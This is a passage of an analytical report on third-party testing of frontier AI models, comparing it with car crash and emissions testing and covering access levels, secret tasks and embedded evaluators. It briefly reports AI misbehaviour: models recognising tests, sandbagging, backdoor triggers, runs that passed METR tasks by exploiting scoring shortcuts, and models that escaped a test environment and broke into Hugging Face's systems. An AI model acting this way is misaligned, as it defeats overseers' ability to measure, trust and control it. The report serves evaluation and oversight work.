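**Independent trials.** Suppose a tester writes 10 tasks, rewords each of them 30 times and sees no failures in the 300 results. If all versions of a task succeed or fail together, the tester has only 10 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26%, not 1%. Writing more distinct tasks helps. The same problem affects the sampling error of benchmark scores. An average can also hide a risk in deployment, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses and a method for bypassing its safeguards can work for thousands of people on the same day. Cars that run the same software share weaknesses too,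 but each car still has to encounter the dangerous situation on the road before it fails.

Software updates can change both Waymo's cars and a language model, and earlier test results then need new evidence to support them. A better scaffold or a larger budget can also raise a model's score while its weights stay the same. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a token limit, which caps how much text a model can process. A score under a low limit may not carry over to a user with a higher one. Testers can record the version, scaffold and budget, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

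**Recognisable failure.** A crash that triggers an airbag is hard to miss, but NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo has to correct its human benchmark for this. A model's failures can be much harder to see. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* warns that an AI agent can reach the right result through harmful or dangerous steps, which a tester will miss by checking only the result. Reading the logs catches some of these cases. But if the checker finds only half of all failures, a clean record supports an upper bound of 6/*n* on the failure rate instead of 3/*n*. If a model gives someone dangerous advice, the harm may occur months later and not appear in any log.

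### One success and many failures

A single genuine takeover, like those on AISI's ranges, proves that a model can attack that particular network. To prove that it cannot, an evaluator would have to rule out every prompt, tool, budget and round of further training that anyone might try. The same asymmetry applies to cars, since one crash proves that a car can crash, but it matters less because people already accept that cars crash and want to know how often.

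The asymmetry remains even with the 3/*n* rule, because the rule only limits the success rate under the conditions tested. If a model fails 300 times in a row to break into a network, its success rate with that scaffold and budget is probably below 1%, which can still be enough for an attacker who makes thousands of attempts. With a better scaffold, the success rate could be 20%. The 300 failures don't rule that out, and nobody can sample randomly from scaffolds that do not exist yet.

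Poor access makes negative results even weaker evidence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. A model that completes a dangerous task under these conditions has still shown that it can do it, but if it fails, the evaluator cannot easily tell whether the model lacked the ability or the evaluator lacked the means to bring it out.

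A success needs checking because the task may have leaked into the training data or the setup may have been faulty, as it was for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmarks can overestimate and underestimate progress at the same time. It recommends open-world evaluations, which depart from the standard benchmark format and can give early warning of new capabilities. Critics can easily dismiss these evaluations as unscientific, but one well-documented run can be enough to show that something is possible, even if it gives no usable success rate.

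Negative results can still be useful, and they are more convincing when skilled evaluators have worked hard on elicitation, including by training the model further, and the model fails even at an easier step that the dangerous task requires. If a model cannot navigate a simple network with full instructions, it is unlikely to take over a complex one alone. But a human expert might supply the missing step, so the conclusion would apply only to the model working by itself and to the elicitation methods available at the time.

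### Narrowing the claim

An evaluator may reply that nobody needs a failure rate for everything a model could do. A bank, for example, may only want to know how often its customer-service chatbot grants the wrong refund. The bank can keep the model version and instructions unchanged, draw a random sample of 300 real conversations about refunds, and have two people check each decision against the bank's policy. If they find no errors, the bank can say the error rate is probably below 1% until it updates the chatbot or customers start asking for different things. All five assumptions are then at least plausible. Trials of language models in hospitals and other workplaces can narrow the question in the same way.

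This is a good reply, and the insurance company's drone tests show that it can satisfy a regulator. But a 1% error rate may be too high. At 10,000 refund conversations a day, it allows up to 100 wrong refunds daily. To support a rate below one in 10,000, the bank would need 30,000 conversations without a wrong refund. A chatbot can produce those much faster than a car can drive millions of miles, so most of the work is likely to be checking them.

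Evaluators can also narrow the claim to one threat. They might ask whether a person with no hacking experience, a week and $1,000 of computing could use a given model to take over a typical small company's network. They would recruit such people, build several networks of that type and count the successes. The result would be much easier to interpret than a general cyber score. It would not cover an experienced criminal with a larger budget, and the evaluators would still have to choose which threats to examine, including some that have never occurred.

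A passing result applies elsewhere only if somebody keeps the system within the tested conditions. Waymo can keep its cars on mapped streets, and a bank can decide which tools its chatbot has. A developer that sells API access has less control, although it can monitor use and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 3, it loses that control, and a test of one deployment gives little assurance about the others.

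## Who decides what is tested, and under what conditions?

Whoever chooses the conditions of a test also decides what the result can be used for. An evaluator who may test a chatbot only in English, for one week and on an early version, learns little about how the released product will behave in Polish. Someone has to choose the tasks, any pass mark, the date and the product version, and decide whether to publish the result. Crash testers, the TEFs, emissions regulators and frontier developers divide these choices differently.

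### Four arrangements

Euro NCAP makes nearly all the choices in its crash tests. It writes the protocols and scoring rules and publishes them in advance. It usually buys the car anonymously from a dealer or, if the model is not yet on sale, picks one from those the factory has built. It publishes the rating whether or not the manufacturer likes it. Fiat's Punto earned five stars in 2005 but none when Euro NCAP tested the ageing model again in 2017 under much stricter rules. Fiat could still sell the car, because the legal safety requirements are separate.

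A TEF's client picks services from the catalogue, decides which version to test and when, and keeps the report. It can leave out any test it expects to fail, or skip the TEFs altogether. *Europe launches massive AI test facilities*, the press release for the TEFs' official launch in 2023, compares them to Euro NCAP and calls them a safety filter between new technologies and citizens. That is misleading, because TEFs cannot stop a technology from reaching citizens.

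Emissions regulators set both the limit and the test procedure, and a manufacturer may not sell a product that fails. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are much looser. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. The tests must also show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes. These criteria leave open which tasks to set and what score is too high. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an EU workshop on who counts as a qualified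 and independent evaluator.

For frontier models, the developer and the evaluator settle most of the details of the test in a contract. The developer decides whom to invite, when, and which version of the model to provide. The evaluator often brings its own tasks.

| | Euro NCAP | TEFs | Car emissions law | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the tasks? | Euro NCAP | The client, from a catalogue | The regulator | Often the evaluator, within an agreed scope |
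| Who sets the threshold? | Euro NCAP | The client | The regulator | The developer, in its safety policy, if anyone |
| Who picks the date? | Mostly Euro NCAP | The client | The law, which requires approval before sale | Mostly the developer |
| Who picks the version? | Euro NCAP | The client | The manufacturer, which presents the car | The developer |
| Who may publish? | Euro NCAP | The client | The regulator | Whoever the contract allows |

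### How makers tune products to a known test

If only one crash angle counts towards a car's rating, engineers with limited time and money will work on that angle, and the rating can become misleading without anyone cheating. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began testing what happens when the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars accordingly. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs with its top mark in this test and repeated the test on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned the same mark, so the original results, though accurate, were a poor guide to how well the cars protected a front passenger.

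Volkswagen went much further by using software that detected when a car was being tested. In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The software recognised the test from signals such as speed, steering-wheel position, air pressure and engine running time.

The official test could not reveal the cheating, because the cars ran their full pollution controls whenever they were tested. It came to light because the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on American roads. They fitted portable analysers to three cars and published the results in 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, generally met the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and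 recalled its cars, but California's regulator tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its next diesel models, the company admitted using the cheating software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

The engineers who tested Volkswagen's cars never saw the software. They needed only ordinary cars, a measuring instrument and conditions that Volkswagen had not chosen, and they did not need the company's permission. Anyone who pays for API access to a released model is in a similar position, but an evaluator who wants to test a model before its release needs the developer's permission, because the only copies are on the developer's servers.

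The EU had already been preparing an on-road test. It became compulsory alongside the laboratory test, for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. The car carries a portable emissions analyser on a drive of 90 to 120 minutes in town, in the countryside and on a motorway. The rules limit conditions such as temperature, altitude and the share of each type of road, but they do not prescribe one route. Manufacturers know the range of conditions but not the exact trip, so they have to make the car reasonably clean across the whole range. The results are less precise than those from a laboratory because traffic differs between trips. The EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly because portable instruments are less exact.

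Frontier models sometimes recognise tests too, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the company's guide for outside evaluators.

### How a frontier evaluation gets its scope

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, describes three jobs that its members give to outsiders. Outsiders can confirm the developer's own work, for example by rerunning a test whose result was close to a danger threshold. They can test the model with entirely different methods, including attacks on its safeguards. They can also supply expertise that the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biosecurity. The Forum says developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which means the developer normally decides which of these jobs to assign.

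An outside evaluator's role in testing affects what they can find. An evaluator who reviews the written description of a hacking test may notice that its puzzles don't resemble real attacks, but will probably miss a bug in the scoring code. Designing a new attack may let them discover a risk the developer never considered.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how outsiders reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. For the launch, OpenAI trained the model further to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat this work, so OpenAI instead showed them its methods and results over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It changed its training process in response and published its reasons for the recommendations it rejected. This was a serious review,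 much like LNE's review of Median's documents, but the reviewers did not run a different training method, so they could not find out what it would have produced.

In its 2026 guide, OpenAI asks evaluators to decide first what they want to claim, because each kind of claim needs a different scaffold (OpenAI's word is "harness"):

- To find out what a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use.
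- To compare models, the evaluator should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use the same scaffold or set of scaffolds for all of them.
- To test safeguards, the evaluator should mount the strongest credible attack that the relevant attacker could manage within a stated budget.

Whether a scaffold is suitable depends on the claim being tested. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the scaffold condensed earlier material, which kept the relevant parts available to the model during a long task. A scaffold without this feature might still allow a fair comparison between models, but its results would understate GPT-5.5's ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly holds that evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but may need different prompts for different models when they want to measure each model's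 best performance.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded in some runs by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The rule about shortcuts alone roughly halved the result, so readers would want to know if the developer had written it.

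### Where developers and evaluators disagree

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, published its own minimum standard, AEF-1, in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, founded and chairs the network. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, says it applies AEF-1 by asking for enough access to do the job and reporting publicly if it didn't get it. It also says it discloses conflicts of interest, chooses its own methods and controls the analysis.

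OpenAI and SecureBio disagree mainly about control. Both want reports to describe the model version, tools and scaffold, and both reject payment that depends on the result.

Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing and to treat anything they learn from an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI says that it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved critical work by METR and Apollo Research, among others. However, the excerpts do not limit its grounds for refusing approval. One excerpt exempts non-commercial research on model versions that the public can already use. SecureBio also shows developers its drafts so that they can point out confidential business information, but it gives them no authority to remove unfavourable findings. If it redacts something, it states whether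 the redaction matters to the conclusions.

Evaluators have since gained more access and more control over what they publish. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI could still redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. In September the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) called for evaluators who work inside companies to have full editorial control. In October Anthropic announced it would host METR staff on terms that allow narrow redactions but no veto. OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors let them publish independently, although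 the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Timing is harder to settle. The Frontier Model Forum leaves timing to developers, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may then commission reviews when it expects good results. A fixed schedule prevents this, but gives staff time to tidy up the documents before each visit. Inspectors of nuclear material, drug factories and restaurant kitchens avoid this by arriving unannounced. At an AI company, a surprise visit could force staff to pause a large training run, and the visitors would first need vetting and secure laptops. Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators who are always on site, with some teammates outside the company to check that they haven't grown too close to it. Euro NCAP can buy a representative product at the retail price, but an evaluator of unreleased models needs a contract or a law to get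 access to one.

There is also some tension over methods. OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the most out of its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own coding agent. This is a sensible guard against weak scaffolds, but an evaluator who ran only the baseline would test the model only in ways its developer expected. Evaluators can avoid this by running the baseline and then trying something different, which OpenAI's request allows.

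*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, cannot stop developers from using future access as leverage. An evaluator may have full editorial control and still soften a report in the hope of being invited back. The criticism seems right, and better contracts will not solve the problem as long as the developer picks the evaluator. Legislation doesn't necessarily solve it either. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an annual outside audit, but the developer hires the auditor. If a regulator assigned evaluators to developers, evaluators would no longer risk losing the next invitation by writing a harsh report.

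### Starting from the user's objective

In August 2026, NIST proposed an evaluation method that starts with the organisation that will use the AI. Its draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until 6 October, sets out a four-stage method for turning that organisation's objectives into a tailored assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon. Like a decathlon, the assessment has several events. The organisation puts the system through them and uses tools to collect data on what NIST calls blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

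Suppose a housing office wants a general-purpose model to draft replies to tenants' repair requests. The office's objective is to answer faster without overlooking an emergency. That calls for at least two blocks, one for the staff time spent on each request and one for the share of emergencies the system fails to flag, because a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

The office could then design an event for each. To measure missed emergencies, it could replay 300 old messages about real emergencies, including gas leaks that tenants described only as "a funny smell". To measure time, it could run a month-long trial that randomly assigns half of new requests to staff who use the system and the rest to staff who don't. The tools might be a form on which two experienced officers independently label each message, and the time log in the office's software.

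If the model flagged all 300 emergencies, the 3/<em>n</em> rule would support a miss rate below 1%, which is probably still too high for gas leaks. The office might therefore keep a person reading every message and use the model only to write the replies, which would save less time. It should set the acceptable miss rate before it sees the results, when it has less reason to be lenient.

NIST provides the method, while the office chooses the tasks and the pass mark. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American standards organisation ANSI, contrasts this tailored approach with one-size-fits-all tests. However, two housing offices that design different events cannot compare their results, and an office that has already decided to buy could choose easy events. The method is also less suited to frontier risks. A housing office has no reason to test whether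 the model in its software could help a stranger attack a hospital, so somebody with a wider responsibility has to set that objective.

### Public protocols and secret tasks

Other industries have faced the same choice between fixed and flexible tests. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on eight case studies by outside experts, in fields including aviation, medicines, nuclear energy and cybersecurity. Microsoft concluded that every testing regime involves trade-offs between aims such as safety, efficiency and innovation. Strict tests before release, as in aviation and medicines, give strong assurance but are expensive and slow to adapt. In cybersecurity and bank stress tests, testers adapt more readily and use the results more to understand risks than to approve or reject a product. Microsoft commissioned the case studies and develops AI itself,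 so it has an obvious reason to prefer a regime that cannot block a launch. Still, the emissions case supports the point about slow adaptation, since Europe kept using an outdated laboratory cycle for years after engineers had learned to optimise for it.

A fixed public protocol lets anyone check the result. If a carmaker disputes a crash rating, it can repeat the test in its own laboratory. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that AI evaluators be as transparent as possible by default, partly so that others can replicate their work. However, public tasks can leak into a language model's training data even if the developer never meant to cheat.

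Secret tasks reduce this problem, which is why NIST keeps its test data secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes two other examples. The industry consortium MLCommons runs its AILuminate benchmark privately and holds prompts in reserve so that it can rotate them. Google DeepMind researchers have described a set-up in which Google cannot see an evaluator's prompts.

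But a developer can't easily contest a test it has never seen. Suppose a model fails 12 of 100 secret tasks, and 8 of those 12 were impossible to pass because of a missing file or a wrong answer key. The model failed only 4 of the 92 valid tasks, so its failure rate is about 4%, not 12%, but the developer can't show this without seeing the tasks. Faulty tasks are common enough that OpenAI wants evaluators to treat them as a standard risk.

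Changing the tasks also makes it harder to follow progress. If scores rise from 60% to 70% after the tasks change, the models may have improved or the new tasks may be easier. The evaluator can separate the two by running an older model on the new tasks. METR did something similar when it retested models after expanding its set of tasks and moving to different software. Retesting costs money, and it only works while the older model is still available.

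The on-road emissions test suggests a compromise in which evaluators publish the range of tasks, the scoring rules and the budget but keep the individual tasks secret. They can also check whether tasks have leaked. SecureBio, for example, keeps some tasks entirely to itself and compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other tasks. If a model does much better on the others, it may have been trained on them. Evaluators can publish tasks after retiring them, so that developers can check their old scores for mistakes.

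This would be reckless for a task that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous. AISI describes a tension between being open about methods and keeping others from replicating dangerous capabilities, and it treats what to share as an open question. For such tasks, the developer and the evaluator could agree in advance on a referee with the necessary expertise and security clearance. The referee would inspect any disputed task and correct the score if the task was faulty.

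## Can outsiders test a model properly without holding its weights?

ILVO had physical access to Exobotic's spraying robot when testing it. A tester with that access can attach sensors, run the battery flat and, if the owner agrees, take the pump apart. Staff at agrifoodTEF similarly run a client's image-recognition model themselves, in the field.

Third-party evaluators of closed frontier models rarely get comparable access. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the evaluators see its output and anything else the developer agrees to show them. How much they need to see depends on what they are trying to find out.

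### From a public API to a copy of the weights

In a January 2026 paper on dangerous-capability tests, Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. Black-box access lets evaluators send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access also gives them some information from inside the model and lets them train it further. White-box access lets them inspect and change all of the model's internal calculations.

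Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model can write working attack code for a hospital's patient-record software. If they ask through the public API, the model will probably refuse. The evaluator then knows that the safeguards held against these requests, but not what the model could do without them. Rate limits may also leave too few runs for reliable statistics. And because the model is already on sale, any findings come too late to affect its release. But testing this way adds no security risk, since every customer has the same access.

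The developer can allow a better test by opening an API before release and removing the safeguards. It can provide a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. If the attack code still doesn't work, the evaluator can rule out refusal as the cause. The evaluator can also turn the safeguards on and off to measure how much protection they add. But a dishonest evaluator, or a thief with the evaluator's password, could then use the model for a real attack.

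Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they work towards an answer. Reading it helps to explain a failure, because it may show that the model misunderstood the task, lacked a tool, or suspected a test and held back. If internal documents show that the developer's own staff got working code from the model with a better scaffold, the evaluator knows that its own failed attempts did not reach the model's limit. Sometimes evaluators get only a one-line summary of this information. In 2025, OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but did not share those results. Fuller documents can contain trade secrets and weaknesses in the safeguards, and an evaluator who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another.

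Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the evaluator supplies, such as solved hacking exercises. If the score then jumps, the model was already close to having the ability. This matters most when users will also be able to fine-tune the model.

Grey-box access can also include the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose the model has a one in 10,000 chance of answering "yes" to a question where "yes" would be dangerous. An evaluator who could only collect answers would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a "yes". With the probabilities, the evaluator could find that risk in a single run. This works well for short answers, but there are countless ways to write working attack code, and no single probability covers them all. Researchers have also used such probabilities to infer details of a model's size and design, which a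 developer may want to keep from competitors.

Inspecting a model's internals means looking at activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output, and at gradients, which show how small changes in the model would change the result. The evaluator might train a probe, a small program that looks for patterns of activations linked to deception. The evaluator might also alter the activations and see whether the model then completes a task it had failed. Both methods could help expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. However, someone with enough data on activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including the weights.

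Even this does not require a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can run the evaluator's analysis on its own servers or invite the evaluator to its offices. A copy mostly gives the evaluator more control. The evaluator can keep the exact version for years, run as many tests as its computers allow, and hide the tasks from the developer. But if the copy is stolen, nobody can cut off the thief's access the way a developer can close an account, and the thief can cheaply train away the model's safeguards.

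### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in technical terms. It names three standards that could count as appropriate, and Charnock and colleagues match each one to an access level (AL).

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
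| AL1 | Black-box, with a helpful-only version and visible reasoning | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box, with fine-tuning | Substantial | At least 20 business days | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | More innovative | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

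The matching is the researchers' own interpretation. They acknowledge that others could read the Code differently, and that following best practice may not be enough to comply. The Code is firmer on some terms. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and methods of testing, and it requires developers to give outsiders who monitor a released model the version with the fewest safeguards, together with its chains of thought. The researchers infer that evaluators should get the same before release, because the security risk and the cost are similar. Whether a regulator can force a developer to give outsiders access is a separate legal question.

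Twenty business days would be much longer than some evaluators have had. Anthropic gave outsiders about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published before taking its present name in February 2025, reports that automated tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Tests with manual elicitation and new attacks took another one to two weeks, and the most thorough work, such as expert attacks and uplift studies, could take several weeks. Twenty business days would therefore leave room for the first two kinds of test but make an uplift study difficult. The institute saved time by designing and reviewing its tests before it received the model.

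More time does not always help by itself, because a developer that keeps changing its model may release something different from the version the evaluator spent a month on. But an evaluator with only three days cannot read a thousand pages of internal reports. Deeper access can make up for some lost time, since next-word probabilities give more precise results from fewer runs. The types of access are not interchangeable, though. A full description of the training data will not reveal a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) as reliably as examining the model's internals might.

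### Why black-box testing can miss things

Testing a model from the outside can miss a backdoor. Suppose a model behaves normally until its instructions contain a certain three-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible phrases, so ten million test questions, each with a different phrase, would cover fewer than one in ten million of them. An evaluator with access to the model's internals could also look for the backdoor there, but might still not find it.

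Another objection is that outside evaluators may see the model too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer's staff may use a model for months before release, and the risk during that time depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use.

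This is a strong argument against testing only the finished product, but it is not an argument for handing over the weights. To find out whether the company monitored earlier versions, an evaluator needs records, staff to interview and access to the monitoring system, because a copy of the final model would not show this.

### Three replies from developers

Developers can answer that for many tests, evaluators need only observe a model's behaviour. When the two Astra models took over AISI's hardest simulated network, nobody had to look inside them to know they could do it. The engineers who caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests did not need its software either.

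The AI Security Institute asked developers for a helpful-only version of the model alongside the one for release, safeguards it could switch on and off, fine-tuning through an API, regular technical discussions and their own test results. It did not ask for a copy of the weights. Since the institute regularly tests frontier models, this is good evidence that outsiders can do much of the testing without the weights. It is weaker evidence that weights would add nothing, because the institute may have asked only for what companies were likely to grant.

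The institute wanted a guarantee that developers would not log its tests. An evaluator who sends secret tasks to a developer's servers has to trust the developer not to save them. This is one of the few problems that a private copy of the model would solve completely.

Holding the weights of a large model is also expensive, because outsiders need the computers to run it. Even the US government has this difficulty with models whose weights are free. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that NIST looked for companies to host open-weight models for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for national security risks. Giving outsiders access on the developer's own systems costs money too, because the developer's staff must supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, perhaps in the busy weeks before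 a release.

The risk of theft is the most serious objection to sharing weights, but it is a much weaker objection to lower levels of access. Developers already let some paying customers fine-tune models through an API. Charnock and colleagues recommend ordinary precautions from other industries, including temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, supervised reading rooms and a rule that each evaluator sees only what the job requires. They conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today, which seems right.

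White-box access is harder to judge because its best results come from models whose weights anyone can download, and as of January 2026 the researchers knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model. Better tools, such as secure enclaves, could make it safer. An enclave is protected hardware that can run a calculation without showing either side the other's data. But enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and these tools need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large models.

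How much access evaluators need also depends on the result, because failing to elicit dangerous behavior is weaker evidence of safety than succeeding is of danger. A developer that wants outsiders to confirm that its model is safe therefore has to give them more access than a developer whose model has already proved dangerous.

### NIST's middle way

In outside testing, the developer often wants to protect its software and the tester wants to protect its test data. NIST found a practical way to do both for face recognition years ago. Developers send NIST compiled software, which a computer can run but a person cannot easily read, and NIST runs it on its own machines against images the developers never see.

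*CHEXIA-FACE Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2016) sets out the timetable for one such test. Developers could submit algorithms in three rounds between December 2015 and July 2016. NIST planned to give participants interim results after the first two rounds and publish a final report at the end of the year. The plan allowed anonymous participation.

Interim results reveal a little about the hidden images, because a developer who learns that one version did better than another can keep the better one. Two rounds reveal very little, but after hundreds of attempts a developer could tune its software to the test without seeing the images. A tester who runs a permanent leaderboard therefore needs to limit submissions or replace the data from time to time.

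Software on the tester's machine could also try to send the data back to its developer. In a separate programme on finding backdoors, NIST runs participants' software in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with no network connection. The software receives the whole file of a trained model, which is far more than an API would provide, and estimates the probability that someone has planted a backdoor in the model.

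NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) applies hidden testing to general-purpose models. In one track, data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. In the other, model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. NIST tests models in the order they arrive and will accept only a few from outside in the first phase. Unlike the TEFs, NIST plans to publish every score on a leaderboard that names the model.

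The programme began with three image tasks and results from one "example model", which NIST's *AITE Overview* lists as open source and dates to autumn 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tasks. The last column, calculated from NIST's formulas, gives the score a program could get without using the images.

| Task | What the model must do | Trials | Example model | Without looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
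| Quantum dots | Estimate from an electrical measurement whether a device contains no dot, one dot or two | 641 | 0.27 | At most 0.22 |
| Human genome | Decide whether someone has correctly identified all the listed genetic variants | 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

On two tasks, the example model did worse than a program that ignores its input. The first task involves quantum dots, which are tiny structures that trap single electrons. Under the scoring rule in NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026), a program that gives each of the three possibilities a probability of one third for every image has an error of at most 0.22, and the model's error was higher. On the genome task, the model did worse than a program that always answers "yes", which would make every possible error of one kind and none of the other,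 for an average error rate of 0.50. The confidence intervals in NIST's *AITE Test Results* are narrow enough that bad luck is unlikely to explain either result.

The same model did well on public safety. The score combines missed emergencies with false alarms. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) counts a false alarm 20 times as heavily as a miss and assumes that only 1% of clips show an emergency. Under these settings, a single false alarm would add at least 0.66 to the score, so the model must have raised none and missed about 7% of the emergencies. An ambulance service might prefer to penalize misses more heavily than false alarms, and a different model could then score best.

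NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. For example, anyone who saw only the public-safety score in its first results would have badly overestimated how well the model reads images in general. NIST hopes some generalisation will be possible once it has many more tasks. In mid-August 2026, the results page still listed only the example model.

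### Weights or an endpoint?

It is not settled whether a developer must give NIST its weights to take part in AITE. NIST accepts any model that works with its API and meets the rules. It promises to protect submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret. This suggests that NIST expects to receive at least some of the models themselves. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, written for an earlier programme, covers both software and access credentials, so NIST has previously allowed for developers either handing over a system or giving access to it.

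An endpoint, which is an address on the developer's servers, would be enough for scoring. NIST could send each image there with a fixed question, and all three tasks need only text in return.

But if NIST sent its 9,000 hidden public-safety frames to a developer's endpoint, the developer could save them, and the test would no longer be secret. Running the model on NIST's own machines would protect the frames, but the developer would have to give NIST its weights. Face-recognition companies accept this because they send compiled software of modest size. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a frontier model is less likely to agree. The open-source example model avoided the problem because anyone could run it.

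NIST could use endpoints under a contract that forbids logging, as the AI Security Institute wanted, and replace the test images regularly in case someone breaks the contract. It could also try a secure enclave. AITE will be a more convincing example for frontier testing once a closed model has gone through it and both the weights and the test images have stayed secret.

### Moving the evaluators to the model

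In autumn 2026, two developers tried the reverse of NIST's approach and brought evaluators into their own offices. Anthropic went first, giving six METR staff what it calls employee-like access in October. The company also supplied their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Instead, evaluators see the material and publish their evidence and conclusions, apart from what Anthropic redacts. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. This is a fair point, since an evaluator with full access can still design a bad test. Hugging Face is in early talks to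 become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for agreeing the scope, settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing the results.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone would notice it in the models' reasoning. By comparison, Charnock and colleagues had found that the most time any developer gave was 20 business days.

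Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and documents from OpenAI's safety case. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work, and each team member needs OpenAI's approval. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

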